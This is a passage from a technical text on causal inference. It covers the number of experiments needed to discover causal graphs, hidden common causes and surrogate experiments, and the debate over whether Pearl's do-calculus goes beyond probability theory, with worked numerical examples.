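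These counts leave out how much work and data each experiment requires. Randomising 500 variables together may be far harder than randomising one, and the biologist may need many more samples to find out which of the 500 affect a given gene. Eberhardt and colleagues describe their results as the lowest worst-case bounds, a benchmark for practical strategies. Each of their experiments also covers many combinations of values, whereas Emadi, in an earlier section, counted settings that hold variables at fixed values, which is partly why that count grew so much faster.

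### A limit on the size of the group

Often nobody can randomise half of the variables at once. For experiments that randomise at most k variables, with k below N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues give this bound:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k

One method divides the variables into groups of k and randomises all but one of the groups, one group per experiment. It then takes the groups two at a time and repeatedly splits them in half. With 16 variables and k = 4, the first step takes 3 experiments and the second takes 4, for a total of 7.

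They present this number as the minimum for the worst case, but six experiments are enough. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, found that mathematicians had studied the same problem under other names since the 1960s and had tighter bounds. The six-experiment design gives each of the 16 variables a different two-digit code made of the digits 0 to 3. Three experiments each randomise the four variables whose code starts with 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and three more do the same for the last digit. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so every pair of variables gets a directional test. Each variable is randomised in at most two of the six experiments, so for any given pair, at least two experiments randomise neither variable.

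When k divides N, the general version of this design takes (N/k − 1) × log N / log(N/k) experiments, with the ratio of logarithms rounded up. For 1,024 variables and k = 32, that is 31 × 2 = 62 experiments, compared with 11 without a limit and 1,023 with one variable per experiment.

Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues showed in *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) that if an arrow connects every pair of variables, using a fixed rule to choose each experiment from the results of earlier ones doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed in the worst case. This holds for any limit on how many variables each experiment can manipulate.

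### What passive records save

Few real causal graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables, and observational data can show which arrows are missing. The data narrow the candidates to a Markov equivalence class, in which only some edges still lack a direction. In *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, Eberhardt (2008) conjectured that the number of further experiments needed depends only on the size of the largest clique, a group of variables in which an undirected edge connects every pair. If the conjecture holds and this clique has C variables, log₂ C experiments, rounded up, are enough and in the worst case necessary.

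Cliques are hard because knowing the direction of one edge helps little in directing the others. If undirected edges connect A to B and B to C, but not A to C, an experiment showing that A affects B is enough to direct both edges. The last step of the PC algorithm then infers that B affects C. In a clique, every pair of variables is connected, so only the ban on cycles allows such inferences.

A large graph can need very few experiments. If 1,000 variables form a chain of undirected edges, the largest clique has two members, and one experiment that randomises every second variable directs the whole chain. An investigator who can randomise only one variable at a time should start in the middle. That experiment directs at least half of the chain, and repeating the step on the rest brings the total to about ten experiments.

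Eberhardt could not prove the conjecture because of the ways cliques can overlap. For example, if undirected edges connected five variables in a ring, the largest clique would have two members, so the conjecture would imply that one experiment is enough. That experiment would have to randomise exactly one variable in each neighbouring pair, which is impossible in a ring of odd length. But passive observation never leaves such a ring undirected, because unless the arrows form a cycle, two of them must meet at some variable and create a v-structure. Eberhardt found no exception in simulations with more than 2,200 graphs of 12 variables.

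Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) proved it with a colouring argument in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*. The undirected part of an equivalence class never contains a ring of four or more variables without a shortcut across it. Giving neighbours different colours in such a graph takes only as many colours as the largest clique has members. The investigator numbers the colours in binary and uses the digits to choose targets, as in the table for eight genes. Non-neighbours can share a colour because no edge between them needs a direction.

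Of the 29,281 possible graphs on five variables, 12 fit the pattern with undirected edges A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D and D–E. The largest cliques have three members, so three colours are enough: one for C and E, one for B, and one for A and D. Two experiments then determine the direction of all six edges, one randomising B and the other randomising A and D. Hauser and Bühlmann also prove that no choice of targets is guaranteed to reduce the largest clique by more than half, so the bound cannot be lower.

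They then tested their methods on 4,000 random graphs with 10 to 40 variables. With perfect data, the colouring method needed the fewest experiments, but it randomised slightly more variables in total than a method that picked single variables at random from those with undirected edges. The early differences between these strategies were visible with 5,000 samples per experiment but not significant with 500. When data are scarce, estimation errors can therefore matter more than the choice of which variables to randomise.

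When group size is limited, the exact minimum number of experiments remains hard to calculate (*A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph Representation Learning*, 2026). *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (Elrefaev and Pan, 2024) uses optimisation software to find the smallest designs for particular practical constraints.

### Choosing targets at random

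The worst-case bounds assume that the graph is as unfavourable as possible for the investigator's plan. But the graph does not depend on the plan, so an investigator can reduce the expected number of experiments by choosing targets at random. Hu, Li and Vetta prove in *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery* that this number then grows only with log log N, even for the least favourable graph.

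Suppose a million variables form one clique, with a true causal order in which each variable affects all later ones. The investigator flips a coin for each variable to decide whether the first experiment randomises it. Along the causal order, heads and tails will fall in short runs, the longest containing about 20 variables.

The experiment directs every edge between a heads variable and a tails variable. It also directs the edge between two heads variables if some tails variable lies between them in the causal order. The earlier one affects the tails variable, which affects the later one, so the opposite arrow would create a cycle. Only edges within runs remain, and five more experiments can direct the edges in all the runs at once, because log₂ 20 is between 4 and 5. This takes about six experiments in total instead of 20. The method requires large groups of variables. With one variable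 per experiment, the expected number of experiments still grows in proportion to N.

Typical graphs may need far fewer experiments. Hu and colleagues simulated random graphs with up to 15,000 variables and found that, after passive observation, the largest clique usually had two or three members and never more than nine. One or two experiments were nearly always enough. However, their random graphs contain many v-structures, and the researchers do not claim that this model suits every application.

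*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies experiments that each randomise one variable, chosen at random, and leaves the worst-case bounds unchanged. In densely connected random graphs, the expected share of wrongly directed arrows shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In sparse graphs it need not shrink, though it varies less from graph to graph as the graphs get larger. The results allow for hidden common causes, but they assume that randomising a variable visibly shifts everything it affects.

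### Hidden common causes

The logarithmic bound no longer holds if there may be hidden common causes. Eberhardt and colleagues had conjectured that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂ N experiments on groups of variables, would still be enough. Eberhardt (2013) showed in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* that they are not always enough.

His example has three measured variables, which could be a drug, blood pressure and recovery. The drug affects blood pressure, and blood pressure affects recovery. One unmeasured trait, U, influences both drug-taking and recovery, and another, V, influences both blood pressure and recovery. The question is whether the drug also affects recovery directly, not just through blood pressure.

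Tests of independence cannot answer this if each experiment randomises only one variable:

- If the investigator randomises the drug, recovery varies with it either way, because of the route through blood pressure. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure does not help, because blood pressure is a common effect of the drug and V, so the comparison links the drug to V and hence to recovery.
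- If the investigator randomises blood pressure, drug-taking and recovery are still correlated through U.
- Randomising recovery removes the arrow in question.

Randomising the drug and blood pressure together does answer it, because recovery then varies with the drug only if the drug has a direct effect. In general, if hidden common causes are possible, N variables can require N experiments, one of which must randomise all but one of the variables. Eight variables can then require eight experiments instead of four, including one that randomises seven of them.

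More sophisticated statistics would not always help. Eberhardt constructs two models, one in which the drug directly affects recovery and one in which it does not, that have identical distributions under passive observation and under every single-variable experiment. They differ when the drug and blood pressure are randomised together. Among untreated patients with normal blood pressure, 80% then recover in the model without the direct effect and 77.75% in the model with it.

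In a third model, even this difference disappears. The drug has a direct effect only on patients with normal blood pressure, and the effect depends on the hidden traits:

| Hidden traits | Chance of recovery without the drug | Chance of recovery with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| U and V | 0.8 | 0.825 |
| U only | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| V only | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Among patients with U, the drug helps those who have V and harms those who lack it, by the same amount. Among patients without U, it does the reverse. Half the treated patients with normal blood pressure have V, with or without intervention, so the effects always cancel. No experiment on the three measured variables can distinguish this model from the one without a direct effect, unless the hidden traits are measured too.

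This third model violates faithfulness, as the thermostat does, but here the effects cancel between kinds of patients instead of between two routes. The cancellation is also fragile. If 60% of patients had V, the experiment on both variables would show a recovery rate of 79.25% with the drug instead of 80%. The first two models are harder to dismiss because they satisfy faithfulness, yet only a joint experiment can separate them. Eberhardt says it is unclear how common such pairs are, and that they may be rare in practice.

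Stronger assumptions reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose all the relationships are linear, and randomising the drug shows that one unit of it raises blood pressure by 2 points and a recovery score by 7. Randomising blood pressure shows that each point raises the recovery score by 3. The route through blood pressure accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 of the 7 points, so the drug's direct effect is 1 point.

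A set of experiments can recover the graph of a linear model if, for every pair of variables, each is randomised in some experiment where the other is not. Hyttinen and colleagues calculate that this takes nine experiments for 100 variables, while testing each pair in only one direction takes seven. The result does not assume faithfulness, and it allows hidden common causes and feedback. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) finds that when the noise is also non-Gaussian, the minimum number of experiments depends on how many variables must be randomised to break every feedback loop.

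Weakening the faithfulness assumption without assuming linearity requires randomising more variables at once or running more experiments. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes one algorithm that may have to randomise N − 1 variables at once. Another works with smaller groups, provided they are large enough to block every indirect route between two variables, but the number of experiments grows with the square of N.

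### Measuring one average effect

A single trial can measure an average effect even when no experiment can identify the graph. In Eberhardt's example, 77% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 68% if no one did, whether or not the undetectable direct effect exists. A trial that randomises only the drug would find this difference of 9 percentage points, whereas passive records show 18 points because of U. The trial would not show how much of the effect passes through blood pressure, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug may not need to know that.

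Randomising gene A alone gives its average effect on each of the seven other genes, without any knowledge of the graph. The group experiments are meant to find the graph, and they can hide such effects. If gene E affects A only through F, then A does not vary with E in experiment 3, because that experiment also randomises F. The biologist could learn E's total effect by randomising E alone, or by using all four experiments to find the graph and then calculating the effect from the passive records. Only the calculation assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

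Eberhardt concludes that randomised trials cannot, on their own, be a gold standard for causal discovery. This is true of discovering a graph, which always requires further assumptions. Estimating the average effect of one treatment in a trial's population requires far fewer assumptions, because random assignment separates the treatment from all its usual causes, including unknown ones.

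## How a fixed graph reduces the variables that must be randomised

An investigator with ten variables and no causal graph may need nine experiments that each randomise one variable. If she knows the graph, has measured every common cause, and positivity holds, she needs none, because observational data then determine every effect. Most problems lie between these cases. The investigator has a graph she is willing to rely on, but it contains hidden common causes.

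Suppose the fixed graph has ten observed variables and only one hidden common cause, shared by a treatment and an outcome that the treatment directly affects. Observational data still determine the effect of setting any one of the other nine variables, but researchers have to randomise the treatment to learn how it affects this outcome. When there are several hidden common causes, they can sometimes learn a treatment's effect by randomising a different variable, which helps when setting the treatment is dangerous, expensive or impossible.

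### How hidden causes block identification

*Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) uses the example of cholesterol and heart disease. Diet affects cholesterol, and cholesterol affects heart disease. One hidden cause, say income, influences both diet and cholesterol, and another, say stress, influences both diet and heart disease. Experimenters cannot set a person's cholesterol directly.

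Passive records do not determine the effect of cholesterol here. Stress changes people's diets and hence their cholesterol, so people with high and low cholesterol differ in stress too. Adjusting for diet blocks that path but opens another, because both income and stress affect diet.

The obstacle is a hedge, the structure that Shpitser and Pearl found behind every failure of identification. Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022), in *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, use a simpler definition. Start with the outcome and every variable that can still affect it after somebody has set the treatment, and call this set the core. Here the core is heart disease alone, since diet affects it only through cholesterol. A hedge is a larger set that contains the core and meets two conditions:

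- Hidden common causes link all its members, directly or in a chain.
- Every member affects the core, directly or through other members.

Diet, cholesterol and heart disease together form a hedge. No smaller set does, because cholesterol has no hidden link to heart disease without diet, and diet has no effect on heart disease without cholesterol. Elahi, Akbari and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Proxy Experiment Design for Causal Effect Identification* that, under this definition, a hedge exists exactly when the effect cannot be identified, which avoids the mistake Shpitser found in the original corollary.

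The two conditions match the two ways the identification algorithm can shrink a problem. It can drop a variable that does not affect the core, by summing over its values. It can also split off a variable that has no hidden link to the core. In a hedge, every variable outside the core both affects the core and has a hidden link to it, so neither step works.

Randomising a variable removes its hidden links and so takes it out of every hedge. For example, randomising diet removes cholesterol's only hidden link to heart disease, which eliminates the hedge.

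### Randomising a stand-in

A diet trial can answer the question about cholesterol, by the same two steps of do-calculus as in the earlier tutoring example. Rule 3 adds an intervention on diet, which affects heart disease only through cholesterol, and rule 2 then replaces the intervention on cholesterol with an observation:

P(disease | do(cholesterol)) = P(disease | cholesterol, do(diet))

The investigator therefore randomises diet and then compares participants with high and low cholesterol. Suppose she assigns 2,000 people to a fatty diet and 2,000 to a lean one, with these results:

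| Assigned diet | Cholesterol | People | With heart disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty | High | 600 | 180 | 0.3 |
| Fatty | Low | 1,400 | 140 | 0.1 |
| Lean | High | 300 | 90 | 0.3 |
| Lean | Low | 1,700 | 170 | 0.1 |

On either diet, the rate of heart disease is 30% with high cholesterol and 10% with low cholesterol, so high cholesterol raises the risk by 20 percentage points. The trial also measures the effect of the diet itself, which is much smaller. The rate is 16% on the fatty diet and 13% on the lean one.

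Bareinboim and Pearl point out that the formula needs only one diet. The investigator could put everyone on the lean diet and make the same comparison, though using several diets may help her find enough people at each cholesterol level. The graph implies that all the diets give the same answer, as they do here, so different answers would show that something in the graph is wrong.

In 1995, Pearl described two conditions under which a stand-in works. The treatment must lie on every chain of arrows from the stand-in to the outcome, and the treatment's effect must be identifiable once the arrows into the stand-in are removed from the graph. Bareinboim and Pearl later extended the method to sets of variables and proved that do-calculus is complete for such problems.

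### Choosing the cheapest set

With more variables, there may be many hedges and several ways to break them. Akbari and colleagues assign a cost to randomising each variable, which is infinite if nobody can randomise that variable, and look for the set with the lowest total cost that includes at least one variable from every hedge. Computer scientists call this a minimum hitting set problem.

Suppose that diet, exercise and sleep all affect cholesterol, and affect heart disease only through it. Heart disease shares a hidden cause with exercise, exercise shares one with diet and another with sleep, and cholesterol also shares one with each of diet and sleep. Randomising sleep costs 3, diet 5, exercise 9 and cholesterol 50. There are three hedges, each of which also contains heart disease:

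- cholesterol, exercise and diet
- cholesterol, exercise and sleep
- cholesterol, exercise, diet and sleep

The third hedge contains the other two, so any set of variables that hits those two also hits the third. Cholesterol alone hits all three at a cost of 50, and exercise alone does so at a cost of 9, but the cheapest choice is to randomise diet and sleep together, at a cost of 8. The investigator then still has to adjust for exercise, which affects cholesterol and shares a hidden cause with heart disease.

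The exact algorithm by Akbari and colleagues finds hedges as it needs them instead of listing them all first. It removes the cheapest variables one by one until the next removal would make the effect identifiable, then records the hedge that is left. In the example, it removes sleep and records the hedge with diet. The cheapest way to hit that hedge is to randomise diet, at a cost of 5. The algorithm checks this solution and finds that the hedge with sleep remains, so it records that one too. The cheapest set that hits both hedges is diet and sleep, and randomising these leaves no hedge.

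Every successful design has to randomise any variable that directly affects the core and also shares a hidden cause with a member of the core. This is why the single hidden cause in the ten-variable problem makes it necessary to randomise the treatment.

Akbari and colleagues prove that finding the minimum-cost set is NP-complete. A proposed set is quick to check, but no known method finds the best one in polynomial time for every graph. The problem stays NP-complete even if all variables cost the same. Unless every problem in NP has a far faster algorithm than any now known, no fast method can guarantee a cost much below ln N times the minimum for N variables, or 4.6 times for 100 variables. The number of hedges can also grow exponentially. Elahi and colleagues describe a family of graphs in which N variables form 2^(N/2) hedges that contain no smaller hedge, or about a million for 40 variables.

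A hedge needs both hidden links and arrows, so each of the fast heuristics cuts one kind of connection. The first finds the cheapest set of variables that cuts every chain of hidden links between the core and its direct causes. The second cuts every chain of arrows that leads to the core from a variable with which it shares a hidden cause. Either cut breaks all the hedges, but it may cost more than necessary. In the example, the first heuristic selects diet and sleep at a cost of 8, and the second selects exercise at a cost of 9.

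Akbari and colleagues tested the heuristics on random graphs in which each possible arrow was present with probability 0.35 and each possible hidden link with probability 0.25. In most cases the extra cost was negligible, and the heuristics ran much faster than the exact algorithm. The researchers also prove that, for such graphs, when all variables cost the same and the core is a single variable, the better of the two answers costs on average at most 1/0.35, or about 2.9, times the average minimum.

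Elahi and colleagues also made exact answers faster to compute by translating the task into a standard type of logic problem that has fast solvers. On random graphs with 20 to 100 variables, their method was four to five orders of magnitude faster than the earlier exact algorithm. Their heuristic also found cheaper sets of variables to randomise than both earlier heuristics at every graph size they tried. Real causal graphs may be harder to solve than random ones, but at this scale the calculation is likely to be less of an obstacle than getting the graph right.

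### Combining several experiments

The investigator may already have results from experiments that other people designed. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, study which causal effects can be determined from any given collection of such results, with or without observational data.

In one of their examples, some patients take both a blood-pressure drug and a diabetes drug, and the question is how the combination affects cardiovascular disease. The first drug acts through blood pressure, while the second affects the disease directly. One trial randomised only the first drug and another only the second. In some graphs, these two trials are enough:

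P(disease | do(both drugs)) = Σ P(disease | blood pressure, do(diabetes drug)) × P(blood pressure | do(blood-pressure drug)), summed over blood pressure levels

Suppose 30% of patients given the first drug still have high blood pressure. Suppose also that, among patients given the second drug, the disease rate is 20% for those with high blood pressure and 10% for those without. The disease rate with both drugs is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13, although neither trial assigned anyone to the combination.

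The formula still holds if prescriptions of the first drug share a hidden cause with blood pressure and prescriptions of the second share one with the disease. But if another hidden cause also affects both blood pressure and the disease, the two trials no longer determine the answer, and a single trial has to randomise both drugs.

Elahi and colleagues give a general rule, which divides the core (here blood pressure and the disease) into groups linked by hidden common causes. For each group, some experiment in the collection must randomise none of the group's members and at least one variable in every hedge around the group. Without the further hidden cause, blood pressure and the disease are separate groups, and each trial meets this condition for one of them. With it, they form a single group, and neither trial randomises a variable in every hedge around that group.

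Separate experiments can also be the cheapest design. In an example by Akbari and colleagues, two experiments, each randomising one variable, cost 2 in total, while any single experiment that identifies the same effect costs at least 10. Randomising both variables in one experiment would not identify the effect, because each variable has to be observed unrandomised while the other is randomised.

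Lee and colleagues also show that joint experiments do not always replace separate ones. Suppose a web company always randomises two features together and keeps no records of users for whom it set neither. If satisfaction depends on both features, these tests cannot show the effect of setting only the first, because they don't measure how often users would have the second when the company doesn't set it.

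All of this requires positivity, meaning that every combination of values has a nonzero probability. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using two treatments that patients always receive together or not at all. The earlier algorithm returns a formula for the effect of giving one without the other, but the formula uses the disease rate in a group that contains no patients. Kivva and colleagues also construct two models with two outcomes each, both of which fit the same records. When one treatment is given without the other, the two outcomes agree with probability 4/9 in the first model and 5/9 in the second. The original completeness proof by Lee and colleagues also relied on models that violate positivity, so Kivva and colleagues supply a new algorithm and a new proof.

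### Covering every effect

Some investigators want data from which they can later work out the effect of any intervention on the same variables. Kandasamy, Bhattacharyya and Honavar (2019), in *Minimum Intervention Cover of a Causal Graph*, look for the smallest set of interventions whose results determine the effects of all the others. They count each setting of a variable as a separate intervention, so an experiment on smoking counts as two, one with everyone smoking and one with no one smoking.

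Their example has four yes-or-no variables: smoking, alcohol consumption, depression and sleep disorder. In the first graph, one hidden cause links smoking with depression, and another links depression with sleep disorder. The other two graphs each add one more:

| Added hidden common cause | Experiments needed | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passive observation; smoking | 3 |
| Alcohol and smoking | Passive observation; smoking; alcohol | 5 |
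| Alcohol and depression | Passive observation; smoking; alcohol; both together | 9 |

Hidden causes link all four variables in both of the larger graphs, so the size of the linked group does not by itself determine how many experiments are needed. The third graph needs more because smoking and alcohol each affect the group of depression and sleep disorder and each share a hidden cause with it. If k variables are in this position, the cover takes at least 2^k experiments. For k = 10, that is 1,024 experiments, or 59,049 settings of yes-or-no variables.

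This is far more than the number of experiments needed to find an unknown graph, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables if there are no hidden common causes. When there are many hidden causes, an investigator may have much to randomise even with a perfectly accurate graph. But Kandasamy and colleagues show that the size of the cover does not grow with the number of variables if the linked groups stay small and each variable has few arrows. An investigator who cares about only one effect may need much less than a cover.

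### When the graph omits a hidden cause

These savings depend on the graph, particularly on which hidden links it leaves out. Suppose that a quarter of people in the diet trial have an inherited trait that nobody recorded. The trait triples the chance of high cholesterol, from 20% to 60% on the fatty diet and from 10% to 30% on the lean one. Among people with the trait, high cholesterol also raises the rate of heart disease from 10% to 50%. For everyone else, the rate is 10% whether or not they have high cholesterol.

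This model produces the same table as before. Of the 2,000 people on the fatty diet, 600 have high cholesterol, 300 with the trait and 300 without it. Heart disease affects 150 of those with the trait and 30 of those without, or 180 of the 600. On the lean diet, the same calculation gives 90 out of 300.

But the true effect of cholesterol is half of what the stand-in formula gives. If everyone had high cholesterol, the disease rate would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20, and if no one did, it would be 0.10, so the effect is 0.10. The formula overstates the effect because people with the trait make up half of those with high cholesterol but only a quarter of the population.

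A larger trial would only estimate the 0.20 more precisely. Comparing the two diets does not help, because the rates are 0.3 and 0.1 on both. Passive records may also fail to reveal the trait. If it triples the chance of high cholesterol in every diet and income group, then half of the people with high cholesterol in each group have the trait, and a model without the trait can fit the records equally well.

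Comparing the diets would reveal other versions of the mistake. If the trait added 40 percentage points to the chance of high cholesterol instead of tripling it, the disease rate among people with high cholesterol would be 0.30 on the fatty diet and 0.35 on the lean one. With enough data, the investigator would see from this difference that the graph was wrong. Agreement between the diets is therefore some evidence for the graph, but not proof.

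The trait creates a new hedge, made up of cholesterol and heart disease. Only randomising cholesterol breaks this hedge; randomising diet does not. An investigator who adds this link to her graph will learn that the diet trial cannot identify the effect of cholesterol. If she applies Tian and Pearl's formula to each diet group and keeps the tighter limits, she can conclude only that the effect lies between −0.145 and +0.705.

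The trial's direct result survives, however. The fatty diet raises the rate of heart disease by three percentage points in both models.

### Randomising more or assuming more

The example with exercise and sleep shows what a cheaper experiment can require in return. Each design works only if certain pairs of variables have no hidden common cause:

| Variables randomised | Cost | Pairs that must have no hidden common cause |
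|---|---|---|
| Diet and sleep | 8 | Cholesterol and heart disease; cholesterol and exercise |
| Exercise | 9 | Heart disease and each of cholesterol, diet and sleep |
| Cholesterol | 50 | None |

The first two designs also assume that the habits affect heart disease only through cholesterol. The third needs no graph. Which of the first two is safer depends on which hidden causes are more plausible, and that can't be inferred from the difference in cost. If the investigator suspects that an unmeasured factor affects both exercise and cholesterol, the design that costs 9 instead of 8 protects her against it.

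Assumptions also replace experiments in the ten-variable example at the start. Ten variables form 45 pairs, so the graph that makes all nine experiments unnecessary includes 45 claims that two variables have no hidden common cause, in addition to its claims about arrows. Estimating a single effect doesn't require accepting all 45, but a wrong claim about a relevant pair can bias the estimate in a way that the data can't reveal.

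In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) assign a cost to each experiment and each assumption, then look for the combination within a budget that guarantees the narrowest range for the answer. This problem is also computationally hard. A graph with seven yes-or-no variables allows 16,384 candidate experiments, since each variable can be set to 0, set to 1, measured or ignored. In their tests, simple checks of the graph ruled out between 50% and 88% of candidates on average.

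In the main example, 20% of people take a treatment and recover, 10% take it and do not recover, 30% recover without it, and 40% neither take it nor recover. From observational data alone, the share of people who would recover with the treatment but not without it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Measuring the recovery rate either with everyone treated or with no one treated guarantees a range no wider than 0.5, and measuring both guarantees one no wider than 0.4.

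One could also assume that the treatment never prevents anyone's recovery. This assumption alone does not narrow the range, but together with both measurements it gives an exact answer, the difference between the two recovery rates. An assumption can therefore make an experiment's results more informative as well as replace an experiment.

Putting experiments and assumptions on the same list, however, hides a difference between them. Maringgele and Etesami prove that adding an item to the list can never widen the guaranteed range. If the item is an experiment, the narrower range still contains the true answer, barring sampling error and mistakes in carrying out the experiment. A false assumption can also narrow the range, but the true answer may then lie outside it. In the example, the exact answer will be too low if the treatment harms some people. The penalty assigned to an assumption should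 therefore reflect the chance that it is false and the damage a wrong answer would do, neither of which comes from the data.

A third option is to measure something new. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) studies which connections in a hedge an investigator could break by recording an additional variable along them, as measuring tar did for smoking and lung disease in an earlier example. In the diet trial, an investigator who tested for the inherited trait would find that high cholesterol raises the disease rate by 0.4 in a quarter of people and not at all in the rest. Weighting these effects by each group's share of the population gives the correct 0.10 without randomising anything else, but the investigator has to suspect the trait before testing for it.

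## The argument over whether causal notation goes beyond probability theory

In 2001 Pearl wrote that elementary facts such as "mud does not cause rain" "cannot be expressed in the vocabulary of probability calculus". Rain and mud are correlated, and both P(rain | mud) and P(mud | rain) are high, but we can't infer from either that making mud by hosing down a garden won't bring rain. Lattimore and Rohde quote this passage in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) to dispute it. They argue that ordinary Bayesian statistics can answer causal questions, provided the analyst explicitly models what an intervention would change.

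Gelman makes a blunter complaint in his review *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019). He finds it baffling that Pearl complicates statistical problems "by wrapping them in a causal structure", and he doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. But he also agrees with much of the book. He thinks statistics courses pay too little attention to where assumptions come from and dwell on relatively unimportant ones, such as the distribution of the error term in a regression. When Pearl suggested that Gelman's circle saw no need to deal with identification, Gelman answered that causal inference requires it.

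One of their disagreements is about studies whose participants differ from the population of interest. Pearl and his co-author Dana Mackenzie claim to have a method for situations that once appeared hopeless. Gelman replies that statisticians already had poststratification, which reweights the results for each subgroup by its share of the target population. The arithmetic was old, as Gelman says, but it does not include a rule for when to use it. In the earlier Los Angeles trial example, reweighting was right when the cities differed in age but wrong when they differed only in language proficiency, and telling the two cases apart required a causal assumption.

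Pearl also makes a practical case for his notation. In *On Imbens’s Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020), he argues that economists who avoid graphs have trouble working out which variables to adjust for.

### One model for two worlds

Mlodozeniec and colleagues answer a causal question step by step without causal notation. A survey records how severe each person's headache was, what dose of aspirin they chose and how long the headache lasted. The question is how long headaches would last on average if somebody assigned everyone the dose t*. The survey follows this model, in which each noise term is a random number whose logarithm has a bell-shaped distribution, as does the logarithm of severity:

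- Dose = Severityᵃ × noise
- Duration = (Severityᵇ / Doseᶜ) × noise

The exponent c measures how well aspirin works. In one simulation c is 1, so doubling someone's dose halves the expected duration of the headache. But a is 1.5 and b is 2.68, so people with severe headaches take more aspirin and also suffer longer. With the noise levels in that simulation, people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer.

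The analysis then goes like this:

1. Write the probability of each person's answers as P(severity) × P(dose | severity) × P(duration | severity, dose). Give the unknown parameters, such as c, a prior.
2. Add three variables, severity*, dose* and duration*, for a person in a second world where somebody assigns the dose.
3. State what the two worlds share. Severity has the same distribution in both, and so does duration given severity and dose. In the second world, the dose is t* whatever the severity.
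4. Multiply all of this together to get a single joint distribution.
5. Condition on the survey. The answers update the parameters, and the parameters predict duration*.

With θ for the parameters, z for severity, t for dose, y for duration, and a product that runs over everyone in the survey, the joint distribution is:

P(θ) × Πᵢ P(zᵢ | θ) P(tᵢ | zᵢ, θ) P(yᵢ | zᵢ, tᵢ, θ) × P(z* | θ) P(y* | z*, t*, θ)

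The expected value of duration* is proportional to 1/(t*)ᶜ. The analyst therefore concludes correctly from the survey that doubling the assigned dose would halve the expected duration, even though higher doses were associated with longer headaches in the survey.

Lattimore and Rohde had published much the same construction six years earlier, as an algorithm that starts from a causal graph. The analyst draws the graph once for the recorded cases and once for the intervention, omitting the arrows into the treatment from the second copy. Each variable's mechanism has an unknown parameter shared by both copies, except for the treatment's mechanism, which appears only in the first. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write down the two worlds directly and treat a graph as only one way to do so, since a computer program that simulates both would also work.

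Lattimore and Rohde test their algorithm on invented records of 850 cases, which show the same reversal as the drug example. The treatment raises the success rate from 25% to 50% in one group and from 80% to 90% in the other, but overall it succeeds in 54% of treated cases, against 56% of untreated ones. They analyse the records under two graphs, with these results:

| Graph | Everyone or no one treated | Success rate by do-calculus | Success rate by Bayesian model |
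|---|---|---|---|
| Group affects treatment | Everyone | 0.636 | 0.630 |
| Group affects treatment | No one | 0.438 | 0.439 |
| Treatment affects group | Everyone | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| Treatment affects group | No one | 0.556 | 0.555 |

The small differences between the last two columns come from the prior, and they disappear as the records grow.

### What the shared mechanisms assume

The two graphs lead to opposite recommendations from the same records, although both analyses use the same rules of probability. The analyses differ because the two worlds share the distribution of the groups under the first graph, but the distribution of the groups given the treatment under the second.

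The same choice arises with aspirin. An analyst could write the survey as P(dose) × P(severity | dose) × P(duration | severity, dose) and assume that the last two factors stay the same in the second world. This model can fit the survey exactly as well, but it implies that doubling everyone's dose would make headaches last 55% longer. It would be the right model if people rated their headaches after taking the aspirin and the aspirin made the headaches worse.

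Step 3 therefore serves the same purpose as the do-operator. Pearl deletes the equation for the dose and keeps the others, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the others by declaring them shared. We cannot determine which mechanisms to share from the survey or the probability calculus, so the probabilistic version needs the same causal knowledge as Pearl's.

Ordinary probability can express the knowledge that mud does not cause rain if the world with the intervention has its own variables. Let rain* stand for rain on a day when somebody has hosed the garden into mud. "Mud does not cause rain" then implies P(rain*) = P(rain), which contains no do-operator. The meaning of the asterisk is not part of the formula, so the analyst has to supply it, just as Pearl has to attach a causal meaning to an arrow.

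In 2015 the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth doubted that a virtual intervention on a probability distribution could accurately represent a real one. Pearl replied that the do-operator acts on a model of how the data arise, not on a distribution. He added that the calculus predicts the effects of interventions from causal assumptions already in the graph, and does not infer causation itself.

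This part of the dispute is largely about what "probability" means. Pearl is right if it means the observational distribution, as the hierarchy theorem proves, but his critics are right if it means any joint distribution someone can write down, including one over situations nobody has observed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also consider the disagreement mainly semantic. They note that Pearl later contrasted causal concepts with "associational" ones instead of statistical ones, which they find clearer.

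### Recording the regime

The statistician Philip Dawid rejects much of Pearl's apparatus but does not think passive data are enough. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) would rather call most causal inference "assisted decision making". Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one with aspirin and one without. Other people's records help only if their cases are similar in the relevant ways.

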